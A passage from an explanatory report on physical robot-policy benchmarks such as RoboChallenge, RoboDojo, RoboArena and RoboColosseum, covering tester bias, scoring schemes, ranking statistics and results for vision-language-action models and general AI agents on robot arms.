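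The first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks on or around a table, such as stacking bowls, folding a dishcloth, plugging in network cables and making a vegetable sandwich. Each task uses one type of robot. The Aloha and the ARX-5 have 11 tasks each, the UR5 has six and the Franka has two. All policies are tested on the same pairings of task and robot, so this doesn't affect comparisons between them. But if policies do badly at pressing three buttons in order, which is a Franka task, you can't tell from the score whether the task or the arm was the problem.

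A user downloads up to 1,000 recorded demonstrations of each task, trains a model on them and requests a test. Staff then need hours or days to get the props and a tester ready. The robot makes ten rollouts per task, or 300 for the whole benchmark. Users can train a separate model for each task or enter one *generalist* model for many tasks. They don't have to buy robots, but they still have to pay for a lot of computing. Training for a single task took about a day on a machine with eight graphics processors, so training 30 separate models would take about a month.

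### Where the model runs

*RoboChallenge* compares three existing ways of connecting a user's model to a host's robot and adds a fourth.

| Method | What the user supplies | Where the model runs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model submission | The model's files | Host's computer | The host has to recreate the user's software and hardware |
| System submission | A container with the model and the program around it | Host's computer | It may still not run properly, and the user can't easily debug it |
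| Model call | An internet address that the host's program contacts | User's computer | Many users have no public address |
| Remote robot | A program that contacts the robot | User's computer | The host can't check which model is running |

RoboChallenge uses the last method. Its builders had entered competitions that required containers, the kind of software package EUROBENCH used for its scoring programs, and found that containers didn't solve the problem. A large VLA may depend on a particular graphics processor and on specific versions of several programs. If it fails on the host's computer, the user can hardly find out why without full access to that computer.

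A test on RoboChallenge works like this:

1. The user's program asks for an observation. It receives images from the colour and depth cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and the exact time of each reading.
2. The model, on the user's own computer, works out the next movements.
3. The program puts these movements in a queue, with a duration for each.
4. The robot carries them out in order and reports how many are left. The user can't take back a movement once it is in the queue.

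This gives users more freedom than a system in which the robot requests a movement, waits for the answer and then acts, because a program can plan the next movements while the arm is still carrying out the last ones. RoboChallenge also supplies simpler sample code that waits until the queue is empty before requesting a new image, so the arm is still when the cameras take it. If nothing on the table moves by itself, a slow internet connection should then mostly just slow the test down, but it would matter much more if the robot had to catch a ball.

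The drawback is that the host doesn't have the model. DARPA's testers had the code for the LAGR baseline program, so they could run it on every new course. If RoboChallenge replaces a camera, it can't rerun last year's entries to see whether the change affected their scores unless the developers have released their models or agree to take part again.

### How testers changed the score

A person at the test site has to choose the props, place them before each rollout and watch the robot. RoboChallenge's builders say that a model's measured success rate on the same task with the same props could vary from 0% to 100%. To see how much of the variation came from the testers, they had three kinds of people run two tasks.

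*Experienced testers* had collected the training data, and the builders told them to arrange the objects as they had in the demonstrations. *Uninformed testers* read the instructions and started at once, using common sense for everything they didn't mention. *Self-interested testers* had developed the models and wanted them to do well.

The self-interested testers got better results. They adjusted the objects' positions according to what had worked in earlier rollouts, though the placement seemed random. A plot of one tester's box positions, with successes in green and failures in red, shows that the tester had found and used the positions and angles at which the robot was most likely to succeed. The builders call such places "sweet spots". The uninformed testers' results were the least stable, because they didn't know how far the objects were supposed to vary and could place them in a good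 or bad area by accident. The experienced testers were fairer, but people find it hard to reproduce a random spread of positions from memory.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time when the box is in a favourable area that covers 40% of the table, and 20% of the time elsewhere. If *f* is the share of rollouts that start in the favourable area, the measured success rate will on average be

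$$0.9f + 0.2(1-f)$$

A tester who spreads the box's starting positions evenly has *f* = 0.4 and measures a success rate of 48%. One who puts the box in the favourable area four times out of five measures 76%, and one who puts it there only once in five measures 34%. All three test the same policy. More rollouts would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the differences, because each tester is estimating a different success rate.

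#### Matching a reference image

RoboChallenge's solution is to not let the tester choose the objects' positions. The builders withhold some of the demonstrations from the training data they release. Before a rollout, the tester's screen shows the first image of one of these demonstrations overlaid on the live camera view. The tester moves the objects until the two images match, and checks other details such as the position of the table.

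Because testers have to match a picture, every model starts from nearly the same scenes, and testers don't need to know the task well. The builders found that results were more stable than with experienced testers. Their experiment covered only two tasks, but the explanation is convincing, because matching a picture leaves testers little room to look for scenes where a model does well.

The image doesn't control for changes in daylight or for cameras slowly shifting on their mounts. RoboChallenge's builders left these differences in on purpose, arguing that a good policy should cope with them. In support, they changed the background of a typical camera input or covered parts of the input, and found that the models' planned movements hardly changed. This is fairly weak evidence, because it shows how a model responds at one moment, not whether the robot still completes the task. An error of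 a few millimetres doesn't matter when handling a bowl, but it can keep a plug out of its socket. The shirt-folding policy stopped working after its laboratory was reorganised, which also suggests that some policies are sensitive to their surroundings.

### Stable scores and fair rankings

RoboChallenge calls a test *stable* if a model gets about the same score each time it takes it, and *fair* if the ranking of the models stays the same. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B 50% on a bright day, and they score 45% and 35% on a dark one. The test is unstable but fair, because the scores changed and the ranking didn't. A perfectly stable test would also be fair, since identical scores always produce the same ranking.

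Whether fairness or stability matters more depends on the question. A researcher testing whether a new training method beats the old one needs fairness, while a restaurant owner who wants to know how often a robot will drop a plate needs stability and a test that resembles the restaurant.

The image-matching method aims at stability. For fairness, RoboChallenge's builders propose a *comparative protocol*, which they didn't offer at the launch. The tester sets up the scene, the computer picks one of the models at random, and the tester watches the rollout without knowing which model is in control. (RoboArena's many laboratories also test blind.)

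They argue that a tester can't change the order of the models under this protocol if one of them is better. This is true only if the better model is better at every starting position. Suppose A succeeds 90% of the time on the left of the table and 40% on the right, while B succeeds 60% of the time on both sides. With the objects spread evenly, A wins by 65% to 60%. If the tester happens to put the objects on the right in eight rollouts out of ten, B wins by 60% to 50%. This can happen even if the tester doesn't know which model is running and has no preference. Blind testing prevents deliberate favouritism, but the starting positions still need to come from a list or a random number generator.

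### Ten points for a drawer

RoboChallenge reports a progress score alongside the success rate. Staff divide each task into stages and give points for each, ten in all. A stage is *critical* if the task counts as a failure without it. Opening a drawer has four stages:

| Stage | Points | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| The arm reaches the drawer | 2 | Yes |
| The gripper turns towards the handle | 3 | Yes |
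| The drawer opens | 4 | Yes |
| The arm returns to where it started | 1 | No |

A robot loses half a point for each retry. One that reaches the drawer, turns its gripper, fails twice to grasp the handle, then opens the drawer and returns gets 2 + 3 + 4 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 9 points. A robot that opens the drawer at the first attempt but never returns also gets 9, and both count as successes. A robot that only reaches the drawer and turns its gripper gets 5 points and fails. The tester ends a rollout early if the robot fails more than four retries in a row or its score for a stage falls below zero.

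Each task has ten rollouts, so its total score is out of 100. In the first tests, a model called π0 never opened the drawer but scored 50, which is what it would get if it reached the drawer and turned its gripper correctly every time. A developer would learn much more from this score than from a success rate of 0%, because it suggests that the model fails at gripping or pulling.

However, two robots can get the same low score when one stopped early and the other finished after many attempts. On one task, putting a cup on a coaster, a model succeeded in 70% of its rollouts but scored only 63 points. Staff also chose the point values, so a two-point lead on drawers isn't necessarily equivalent to a two-point lead on sandwiches.

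### The first results

The first entries used three publicly available VLAs: π0 and its successor π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, and CogACT from Microsoft. RoboChallenge's own staff trained two of the entries on the benchmark's data, and college volunteers trained the other three.

| Model | Training | Trained by | Success rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Separate model for each task | Staff | 42.67% | 61.84 |
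| π0 | Separate model for each task | Staff | 28.33% | 46.41 |
| π0.5 | Generalist | Volunteers | 17.67% | 31.27 |
| CogACT | Separate model for each task | Volunteers | 11.67% | 21.83 |
| π0 | Generalist | Volunteers | 9.00% | 20.22 |

The detailed results in the same paper list the best entry at 43.7% instead of 42.67%, a difference of three rollouts in 300. The entry completed three tasks every time, including stacking bowls, and never completed seven others. It still got 60 points for sorting books, one of the seven.

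Ten rollouts are too few to say much about any one task, but the average over all 30 tasks is much more reliable. If the rollouts are independent, chance shifts that average by only about 4 percentage points either way, so π0.5's 14-point lead over π0 is very unlikely to be luck.

The comparison with CogACT is less clear because the staff who trained π0.5 had designed the tasks and knew the robots, while volunteers trained CogACT. Some of the 31-point gap may therefore reflect experience in training models for these robots. The generalist models also had only about 50 demonstrations per task, and the volunteers trained one model for each type of robot instead of one for all four.

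Averaged over all five entries, the success rate was 42% on simple pick-and-place tasks, 8% on tasks with soft objects such as cloth, and 5% on tasks in which the robot sees the same thing at different stages. Tasks of the last type are hard for the models tested because they all used only the current image. When a robot has to press three buttons in order, for example, the scene after the first press may look just like the scene before it.

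### Two weaknesses of the design

RoboChallenge's builders admit that they can't tell which model is controlling the robot. A user could run a different model from the one named in the entry, or enter 30 specialised models as one generalist. In theory, a person could even steer the robot. Passing off specialised models as a generalist is especially tempting, because π0.5 scored about 43% with separate models and 18% as a generalist. The builders trust their users and encourage them to publish their models and code so that others can repeat the test. This deters cheating by developers who publish, but developers who cheat have the most reason not to publish.

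They also admit that developers could overfit to the fixed test scenes, although they hadn't seen this happen. RoboChallenge sensibly keeps the reference demonstrations out of the training data, but by default it publishes videos of all the tests, which show where the objects started. A developer could lay out a table in the same way and record new demonstrations from those positions. Publishing the videos makes overfitting easier because RoboChallenge reuses its starting scenes, unlike LAGR, which changed its course every month.

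Outsiders can also use RoboChallenge's public videos to check the scoring. PRM-as-a-Judge's *Leaderboard*, last updated in March 2026, shows scores that another AI model gave to these videos. If a model's score differs from a human tester's on whether a robot folded a cloth, anyone can watch the video.

### Table30 a year later

Emily Chen (2026) counts 41,969 rollouts in *RoboChallenge Annual Report*, a set of slides posted in May. That is equivalent to about 140 complete runs through Table30. Chen is Dexmal's general manager and sits on the committee that RoboChallenge set up in November 2025. According to the slides, the best model's success rate is about 60%, up from 43% at the launch.

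Success rates varied widely between tasks. All three top models stacked bowls and coloured blocks every time. Spirit-v1.5 did best on simple picking, with 85%. WALL-OSS did best on tasks that depend on order or memory, with 40%, and was the only model that could press the three buttons. The best result for soft objects was 13.3%. Table30 has three such tasks, so this is presumably 4 successes in 30 rollouts, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

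Generalist models improved faster. In June 2026 the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reported a 45% success rate for its own model on the generalist track, compared with 37% for the next best, DM0, and 17.67% for the original π0.5 entry. The best generalist model had caught up with the separately trained models of eight months earlier.

Policies almost certainly got better, because stacking blocks every time takes more than a lucky starting position. It is less clear how much of the rise would carry over to new tables, because developers had months to study 30 known tasks with fixed starting scenes. In 2026 Ma and colleagues introduced a second version, Table30 V2, which partly addresses this question. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports that it again has 30 tasks but covers a revised range of skills and adds held-out tracks.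 If a model does well on familiar tasks and badly on held-out ones, its high score on the first version was partly due to preparation.

Chen's slides list 18 new tasks for two-armed robots in V2. RoboChallenge used them for a competition at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, with entries open from 15 April to 15 May 2026. Sixty-eight universities and 28 companies registered. Scores on V2 and the original Table30 aren't comparable, so switching to V2 interrupts the record of progress, as new tests did at RoboCup@Home. RoboChallenge could link the two sets of scores by running the same published models on both.

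### AutoEval: tests without a tester

RoboChallenge still needs a person for every rollout. If each one takes three minutes to set up, watch and score, 41,969 rollouts take about 2,100 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. AutoEval, which Zhou, Atreya and colleagues introduced in 2025, automates these jobs. A user puts a policy in a queue. After each rollout, a trained model decides from the camera images whether the robot succeeded, and a separate policy moves the arm to put the objects back. This lets the robot keep testing overnight.

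*RoboChallenge* counts AutoEval among the systems that host only a few tasks on one or two machines. Part of the reason may be that some tasks are hard to undo. A robot can close a drawer it has opened, but it can't restore shredded paper, and most policies can't take a sandwich apart. Table30 includes both shredding paper and making sandwiches.

Automatic scoring also makes mistakes, though their effect is easy to work out if they are the same for every policy. Suppose the model wrongly passes a share *a* of failures and wrongly fails a share *b* of successes. A policy with a true success rate of *p* then gets, on average,

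$$p_{\text{measured}} = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

If the scoring model makes both kinds of mistake 5% of the time, a true success rate of 90% is measured as 86%, and a true rate of 10% as 14%. The scores move towards the middle, but the order of the policies stays the same. The order can change if policies fail in different ways. For example, the scoring model may misjudge a policy that leaves a drawer open by a centimetre much more often than one that never touches the handle. The host therefore needs to check a sample of rollouts by hand for every policy, including new ones.

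A faulty reset also makes the result of one rollout depend on the one before. If the arm doesn't quite close the drawer, for example, the next rollout starts from an easier position. A thousand such rollouts can therefore contain less information than a thousand independent ones.

### RoboDojo: a human reference and hidden layouts

In July 2026, *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer remote facility with 42 tasks in simulation and 18 physical tasks that users reach over the internet. According to the paper, the physical tests use three models of robot arm, the ARX X5, the Piper and the Piper X, each in a two-arm set-up. Developers connect a policy once, through shared software, and can then test it in simulation and on the robots. The first leaderboard had 30 policies.

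RoboDojo standardises the layout, the equipment, the way staff reset the scene and the lighting. RoboChallenge had deliberately let the lighting vary. Fixed lighting should make scores more stable, but it makes them less useful for predicting how a policy will do where the light changes, such as in a kitchen with a window.

RoboDojo also reports how human experts perform alongside the policies, which helps show whether the policy or the robot is limiting performance. Suppose a policy completes 40% of its rollouts on a task. If an expert operating the same arms completes 95%, the arms are good enough and the policy has a lot of room to improve. If the expert completes only 45%, a better policy may not help much without changes to the gripper or the cameras. NIST uses expert operators in a similar way when it counts their score as 100%. The usefulness of this comparison depends on the controls,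 though, because an expert may fail at a delicate task when the controls give no sense of touch.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) lists the conditions for entering the leaderboard, which address the two weaknesses that RoboChallenge's builders admitted. A policy has to go through the official online test, with three differently seeded runs in simulation and results on all three types of robot, and pass a check for consistent results on hidden layouts. Its developers also have to release the trained model, the code and the videos. Hidden layouts make it harder to benefit from memorised positions, and releasing the model lets others check that it can do what its developers claim. But a company that wants to keep its best model secret can't take part, so the leaderboard may leave out some of the strongest systems.

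Outside developers have used the physical robots. *OpenWAM* (2026), which introduces an openly available robot model, reports tests on all 18 tasks through the official platform. The non-profit foundation AI MMLab Club runs the leaderboard. Chen, Chen and colleagues say it will do so with academic partners and without commercial funding.

First place has already changed hands. At the end of August 2026, Qi Chengyong (2026), in *没有全科优秀，具身模型别想进入百万小时*, reported that Dexmal, the company behind RoboChallenge, had taken the lead. A month later, Gasgoo's *GenRobot Helps Simate Top the RoboDojo Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Leaderboard* (2026) reported that another company, Simate, was in first place, with an entry that people and an automated research system had worked on together. RoboDojo ranks policies separately in simulation and on physical robots, so a claim to first place is hard to interpret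 without the name of the ranking. Automated research also makes the hidden layouts more important, because a system that can try hundreds of variants overnight will find any quirk of a fixed test much faster than a student working by hand.

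## Robot tests spread over many sites: RB2, RoboArena and RoboColosseum

RoboChallenge and RoboDojo give every policy nearly the same scenes on the same robots, which makes scores easy to compare. But a general-purpose policy should work in rooms its developers have never seen, and a few dozen tasks on a few tables are a very small sample of those rooms. A policy that happens to suit those tables can rank above one that is better almost everywhere else. Gläßer and colleagues' tests with drawers showed that more rollouts on the same tables don't fix this, so the solution is to test on more tables.

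Some researchers therefore spread a test over many laboratories, homes or offices and let the tasks differ from place to place. They keep conditions equal only for the systems they are comparing at that moment.

### RB2: combining rankings instead of scores

Dasari and colleagues first presented RB2, the Ranking-Based Robotics Benchmark, at a conference in 2021. They had run the same pouring experiment in two laboratory spaces with the same model of robot arm, and the scores differed by 20%. They concluded that a method's score in one room is a poor guide to its score in another, but that the ranking of several methods tested in one room may well hold elsewhere.

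RB2 works like this:

1. A researcher with a new method downloads the code of the best existing methods, typically the top three.
2. The researcher trains and tests all of them on the same robot. A statistical test decides which differences are large enough to count, and the rest are ties.
3. The researcher uploads the local ranking, the results and the code.
4. RB2 merges the rankings from all laboratories. It gives each method a number for its "worth" and chooses the numbers that make the uploaded rankings most probable.
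5. The new method enters the global ranking only after a second group has tested it.

The last step makes reproducibility part of the rules. It adds little work for the second group, because showing that a newer method is better requires running the current best ones anyway.

Dasari and colleagues tried five methods on four tasks: pouring almonds, scooping, unzipping a lunchbox and fitting blocks into a children's toy. The simplest method looks at the scene once and then carries out the whole movement. It came first or tied for first on every task in both laboratories, and the most complicated method always came last. The order of the other three was less stable. On the unzipping task, one laboratory separated the top four methods and the other found them tied. The merged ranking for this task put one method ahead of another, although neither laboratory had found it better.

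Two laboratories are too few for a global ranking, and RB2's workload makes it hard to add more. RB2 ranks ways of training a robot, so every laboratory has to record its own demonstrations and retrain every method. The pouring task alone took 135 demonstrations, with nine cups in 15 positions each.

### RoboArena: a new task for every comparison

RoboArena avoids the retraining because it tests finished policies. All its sites use DROID, a set-up that many universities already had. It consists of a Franka arm on a movable table, with cameras on the wrist and beside the robot.

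A comparison has four steps:

1. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and sends the internet addresses of the computers that run them, without their names.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction.
3. The robot runs the first policy. The evaluator puts everything back as it was, and the robot runs the second.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which did better and explains why in writing.

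Evaluators can try things that a fixed test would probably leave out. For example, when one evaluator told π0-FAST, the strongest policy in the pool, to do nothing, the robot still moved.

Evaluators earn one credit for each comparison they run, and each credit entitles them to have someone else compare their own policy once. A laboratory therefore does about as much work as it would testing its own policy, but gets results from other sites. Several institutions also donated tests for groups without a robot. The scheme rewards quantity, though, since a careless comparison earns the same credit as a careful one.

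### From pairs to a ranking

To turn pairwise results into a ranking, RoboArena starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each policy a strength, *a* for policy A and *b* for policy B. In the simple form that *RobotArena ∞* (2025) uses for a simulated benchmark, the chance that the evaluator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins 75% of the time. If a third policy, C, has strength 0.5, the model predicts that A beats it 3/3.5, or about 86%, of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded results most probable.

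The model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, which is false when every evaluator invents a new task. On a fairly easy task, policy A might succeed 80% of the time and policy B 40%. A alone then succeeds in 48% of comparisons and B alone in 8%. In the other 44%, both succeed or both fail, and if the evaluator must still pick a winner and chooses more or less at random, A wins 70% overall. On a very hard task, A may succeed 5% of the time and B 1%. Both nearly always fail, so A wins only 52%. The policies are the same in both cases, but based on the second task, the plain model would give them almost equal ratings.

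Atreya and colleagues therefore add difficulty to the model. They sort the comparisons into hidden kinds of task, and for each kind the chance that A succeeds while B fails is

$$\sigma(\theta_A + \psi_A - \tau)\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\theta_B + \psi_B - \tau)\bigr], \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *θ* is a policy's general ability, *τ* is the difficulty of this kind of task, and *ψ* is how much better or worse than usual the policy is at it. The *ψ* terms matter because a policy may be excellent with drawers and poor with cloth.

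Nobody labels the tasks, so the model infers all these numbers from the evaluators' preferences. With seven policies and the default 60 kinds of task, it has to estimate about 550 numbers from only 612 comparisons. Atreya and colleagues add penalties that keep the ability and *ψ* values small, so the ranking can still be sound, but the estimate for any one kind of task can't be very reliable.

### How well RoboArena's ranking did

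Atreya and colleagues tested this at seven universities with seven policies, every general-purpose policy publicly available for DROID at the time. To get a reference ranking close to the truth, which they could check the method's ranking against, they had the evaluator also run the other five policies on the same task after each of the 612 comparisons. They then ranked the policies by their average progress scores over all 612 × 7 = 4,284 rollouts.

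RoboArena then compared the reference ranking with two rankings that took less work to produce. One used only the pairwise preferences, and the other came from a conventional test with 17 standard tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. The pairwise ranking agreed with the reference much better than the conventional one did, and accounting for task difficulty improved the agreement further. About 100 comparisons, or 200 rollouts, were enough for a good ranking, while the conventional test used 308 rollouts.

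The reference ranking favours RoboArena because it comes from the same tasks, rooms and evaluators as RoboArena's paired comparisons. Two of every seven rollouts in the reference also appear in those comparisons. This overlap probably matters little, since 100 comparisons contain less than 5% of the reference's rollouts and already match it well. The shared tasks matter more, because a sample from a set of tasks will usually agree with the whole set better than a test made of other tasks, whatever the method.

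The study therefore shows that 17 standard tasks are a poor guide to how policies handle the varied tasks that researchers at seven universities think of. This is useful to know because the researchers' tasks are much closer to what a general-purpose policy is for. But the study doesn't show that RoboArena would predict a robot's performance in a hotel laundry any better than the standard tasks would. A stricter test would be to rank the policies using pairwise comparisons from four of the universities, then compare that ranking with the results of full testing at the other three.

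The evaluators' preferences conflicted with their progress scores in 11% of comparisons. In one, both policies moved a computer mouse as instructed, but the evaluator preferred the one that succeeded on the first try. Preferences can reflect hesitation and clumsiness that a progress score misses, but they also reflect the evaluator's taste. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

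#### Simulated substitutes

Developers of simulated tests check their results against RoboArena's, which are public. NVIDIA reports that its RoboLab leaderboard correlates strongly with RoboArena's. *MESA* (2026), another simulated benchmark, ranked the policies in broadly the same order, with one pair reversed, but only after retraining them on simulated data. The versions trained on real data succeeded too rarely in the simulation to rank.

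*AnyRank* (2026) shows why such correlations should be treated with caution. It compared seven policies' real scores with predictions from a learned video model and, separately, with results from a small sample of 20 real tests per policy. Both correlated well with the real scores, but only because one policy, PG-Bin, was much worse than the rest. Neither ranked the other six well. A single very weak policy can make almost any test look accurate, and RoboArena's own study also included PG-Bin.

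### RoboColosseum

A network of volunteers is hard to keep going because the students in it have their own research to do. RoboColosseum, which the National University of Singapore, Hugging Face and other partners announced in November 2026, hired up to 30 full-time operators instead. In 41 days they ran 5,699 pairwise comparisons at 124 sites in Singapore, Malaysia and China, including offices, libraries, parks, food courts, factories and homes.

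The project tested five VLAs and three general AI agents in two tracks.

| | Open Track | Fine-tune Track |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Five VLAs and three AI agents | Five VLAs |
| Training for the task | None | 100 demonstrations per task |
| Tasks | A new one for each comparison | 20 fixed tasks |
| Robots | SO-101, Franka, two-armed YAM | The same three and the G1 humanoid |
| Result | Blind pairwise comparisons | Success rate and progress score over 25 rollouts per task |

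The Open Track follows RoboArena's procedure, but the main rating depends on which robots succeeded, and not on which one the operator preferred. The chance that policy *p* succeeds on task *t* is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_p - \beta_t)$$

where *θ* is the policy's ability and *β* the task's difficulty. The rating keeps both results of a pair. If both robots succeed, the task was probably easy, and if both fail it was probably hard, whereas a plain win-or-tie record treats the two cases alike.

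*RoboColosseum* reports policies' abilities on a scale like the one used for chess players, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a policy succeeds at a task 5% of the time (odds of 1 to 19), one rated 400 points higher should succeed about 34% of the time (10 to 19).

Two rollouts give little evidence of how hard a task is, so the operator also rates its difficulty from 1 to 10. The model uses this rating as an initial estimate and updates it with the results. The ratings seem sensible, since systems succeeded in 30.7% of rollouts on tasks rated 1 to 4 and only 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. However, operators record the rating together with the results, and a task may look harder to someone who has just watched two robots fail at it. This bias would not favor either policy in a pair, but if weak policies were often paired with each other, the model would attribute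 some of their failures to task difficulty.

### General AI agents on robot arms

The three agents were built on the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. They had no demonstrations or extra training for these robots, while the VLAs in the Open Track had trained on data from the same type of robot.

At each step the agent received the latest camera pictures, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction. It answered with a single command: move the joints to certain positions, declare the task done, or give up. It also had to write a sentence or two about what it saw and why it chose that movement. An agent could make at most 30 decisions per rollout. Declaring the task done did not by itself count as success.

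The agents did better than the VLAs overall. In 901 comparisons between an agent and a VLA, the agent made more progress in 394 and the VLA in 265, with 242 ties. The agents led by 5.3 percentage points on average, but this varied widely by agent. Opus 5.5 and Astra led their VLA opponents by 12.1 and 11.0 points, while Grok trailed its opponents by 7.5.

Several hundred comparisons are much stronger evidence than a video of one good attempt. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a popular example: an OpenAI employee had Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. The painting was very good, but it was the fifth version. In another test, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 work out how to operate a robot dog, with only three trials of each task.

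Even the systems that did better than VLAs failed most of the time. RoboColosseum's organisers sorted the tasks into six categories, such as stacking objects and handling cloth, and no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category. This illustrates Gao and colleagues' warning that a buyer can't learn from a ranking how often a robot will succeed. The ratings also don't account for speed, except that each rollout has a time limit. An agent moves much more slowly than a VLA because it has to contact its provider over the internet for every decision.

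The delay also weakens the blinding. Operators didn't know which two systems they were watching, but they could probably guess that the one that kept pausing was a general AI agent. This could have affected their progress scores in either direction. The results are also specific to this scaffold, with its limit of 30 decisions and the models set to medium effort.

The similarly named leaderboard RoboColiseum runs its tests in simulation. According to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, general models did better there than specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four general models trailed a specialised policy on actions such as opening doors and pouring. Humanoids are harder still, and Anthropic reports that the most capable general models can't yet control one without help from a policy trained for it, although each generation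 gets closer.

RoboColosseum's agents are already out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (23 November 2026) combines several robot benchmarks into an index in which general language models now rank first and second. It attributes the recent jump to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but says that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

### Do two halves of the network agree?

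RoboColosseum's organisers also ran the kind of check that RoboArena's study lacked. They split the sites at random into two groups, ranked the systems separately using each group's results, and counted how many pairs of systems had the same order in both rankings. They repeated this with many random splits.

On the Franka and the YAM, the two halves agreed on about 85% of the pairs. On the SO-101, the cheapest robot, they agreed on only 59%. Eight systems make 28 pairs, so the halves typically disagreed on about four pairs for the first two robots and about 11 for the SO-101. Two random rankings would disagree on 14 on average. A rise of two places on the SO-101 leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a system has improved.

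The full ranking should be more reliable than these figures suggest, because it uses twice as much data as each half. But the halves weren't fully independent. With 124 sites and at most 30 operators at a time, many operators must have worked at several sites, and some probably contributed to both halves. The same organisation also trained the operators and wrote the rules. The test shows that the rankings for two of the robots mostly hold across sites, but it can't show whether they would hold if another organisation ran the tests, which is an important part of reproducibility.

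#### How many comparisons a ranking needs

The organisers also calculated rankings from random subsets of the data. On average, about 1,123 comparisons gave 90% agreement with the final ranking, and about 4,755 gave 95%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the final ranking includes each subset's own comparisons, and 4,755 is 83% of all the data.

The two studies measured agreement differently, so RoboArena's 100 comparisons may not be as much better as they sound. RoboArena also used only one type of robot, and its seven policies included the very weak PG-Bin. Telling systems of similar strength apart takes many more comparisons, for the same reason that it takes hundreds of rollouts to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70%.

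A network can get by with fewer comparisons if it chooses its pairs well. RoboColosseum sends robots to the pair for which one more comparison is expected to reduce the uncertainty most. Uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so if two pairs are otherwise alike, a fifth comparison of one reduces it about 100 times as much as a 101st comparison of the other. With this method the organisers reached 90% agreement after 400 to 500 comparisons, while random pairing needed about 1,000.

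### Rankings that change with the robot and the track

The Fine-tune Track produced these average progress scores, in per cent:

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | YAM | G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 89.0 | 56.4 | 52.6 | 22.7 |
| π0.5 | 85.4 | 91.2 | 97.2 | 16.3 |
| MolmoAct2 | 71.8 | 78.2 | 72.1 | 19.8 |
| G0.5 | 58.8 | 44.8 | 89.1 | 13.3 |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 55.2 | 59.4 | 48.3 | 23.2 |

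No policy completed a single task on the humanoid, and LingBot-VLA v2, which made the most progress there, came last on two of the other robots. The organisers measure the agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. They call the result, 0.24, weak agreement, but four random rankings would average 0.25, so it is no more than chance would produce. Five policies are too few to prove that skill on one robot never carries over to another, but these results provide no evidence that it does. The tasks and rooms also differed from robot to robot, so differences between the robots' bodies may not explain why the rankings disagree.

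The two tracks also ranked the policies differently. On the Franka, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs in the Open Track but first after training, with a success rate of 84%. G0.5 fell from second to last, with 16%. Across the three robots used in both tracks, 13 of 30 pairs of policies kept their order, compared with about 15 expected by chance.

Both tracks may still be right. The organisers point out that the tracks used different tasks, different starting versions of each model and different ranking methods. Each model also trained for as long as its developer's recipe specified, so the Fine-tune Track compares a model and its recipe together. The Fine-tune Track is more useful to a factory that can record 100 demonstrations of a job, and the Open Track is more useful to a household that expects a robot to work without further training.

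The Fine-tune Track also has the weakness that testing across many sites was meant to fix. The organisers recorded the demonstrations with the same robot and in the same place as the test. All five Franka tasks took place in one office in Shenzhen, so a high score on them shows how well a policy can learn to work in that office.

In the Open Track, MolmoAct2 was the strongest VLA in all six task categories. Several of RoboColosseum's organisers also developed MolmoAct2, the YAM robots follow MolmoAct2's hardware set-up, and the other VLAs used its training data for two of the three robots. Blind comparisons make it hard for operators to favour a policy, but they can't correct for robots that may suit one policy better than the others.

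### What a network can't do

Networks of test sites are bad at isolating the causes of a robot's failures. RoboColosseum can't easily show why the SO-101 rankings depended so much on the choice of sites, because the lighting, cameras, objects, tasks and operators all changed from one site to another. To find out whether the lighting makes a policy fail, testers have to change only the lighting. Atreya and colleagues admit that isolating one factor like this is difficult in RoboArena, and recommend smaller, targeted tests alongside it. The auditors of CALVIN changed only where the blocks started, so they could identify exactly what had lowered the score.

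Networks also have no proven defence against dishonest evaluators. Atreya and colleagues haven't tested the effect of random or deliberately false ratings, and they note that people have already gamed the chatbot leaderboards that inspired RoboArena. Blinding helps only while evaluators can't recognise a policy. In a credit scheme, however, the evaluators are often developers too, and they may recognise their own policy by the way the robot moves or by their server's internet address.

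A large network reduces the effect of a dishonest site. If two policies are equally good and one of seven equally busy laboratories always votes for its own policy, that policy will win 57% of the comparisons instead of 50%. With one dishonest site out of 124, it would win 50.4%. This protection disappears if many sites answer to the same organisation or if a developer can sign up many evaluators.

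Organisers could check a sample of comparisons on video. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that RoboColosseum's partners plan to publish every rollout, including the failures. Outsiders could then check the comparisons too. Anyone watching would quickly spot a false score, but would find it much harder to notice that an evaluator had put the cup back two centimetres further away for the second policy.

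## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: the competition format applied to software agents

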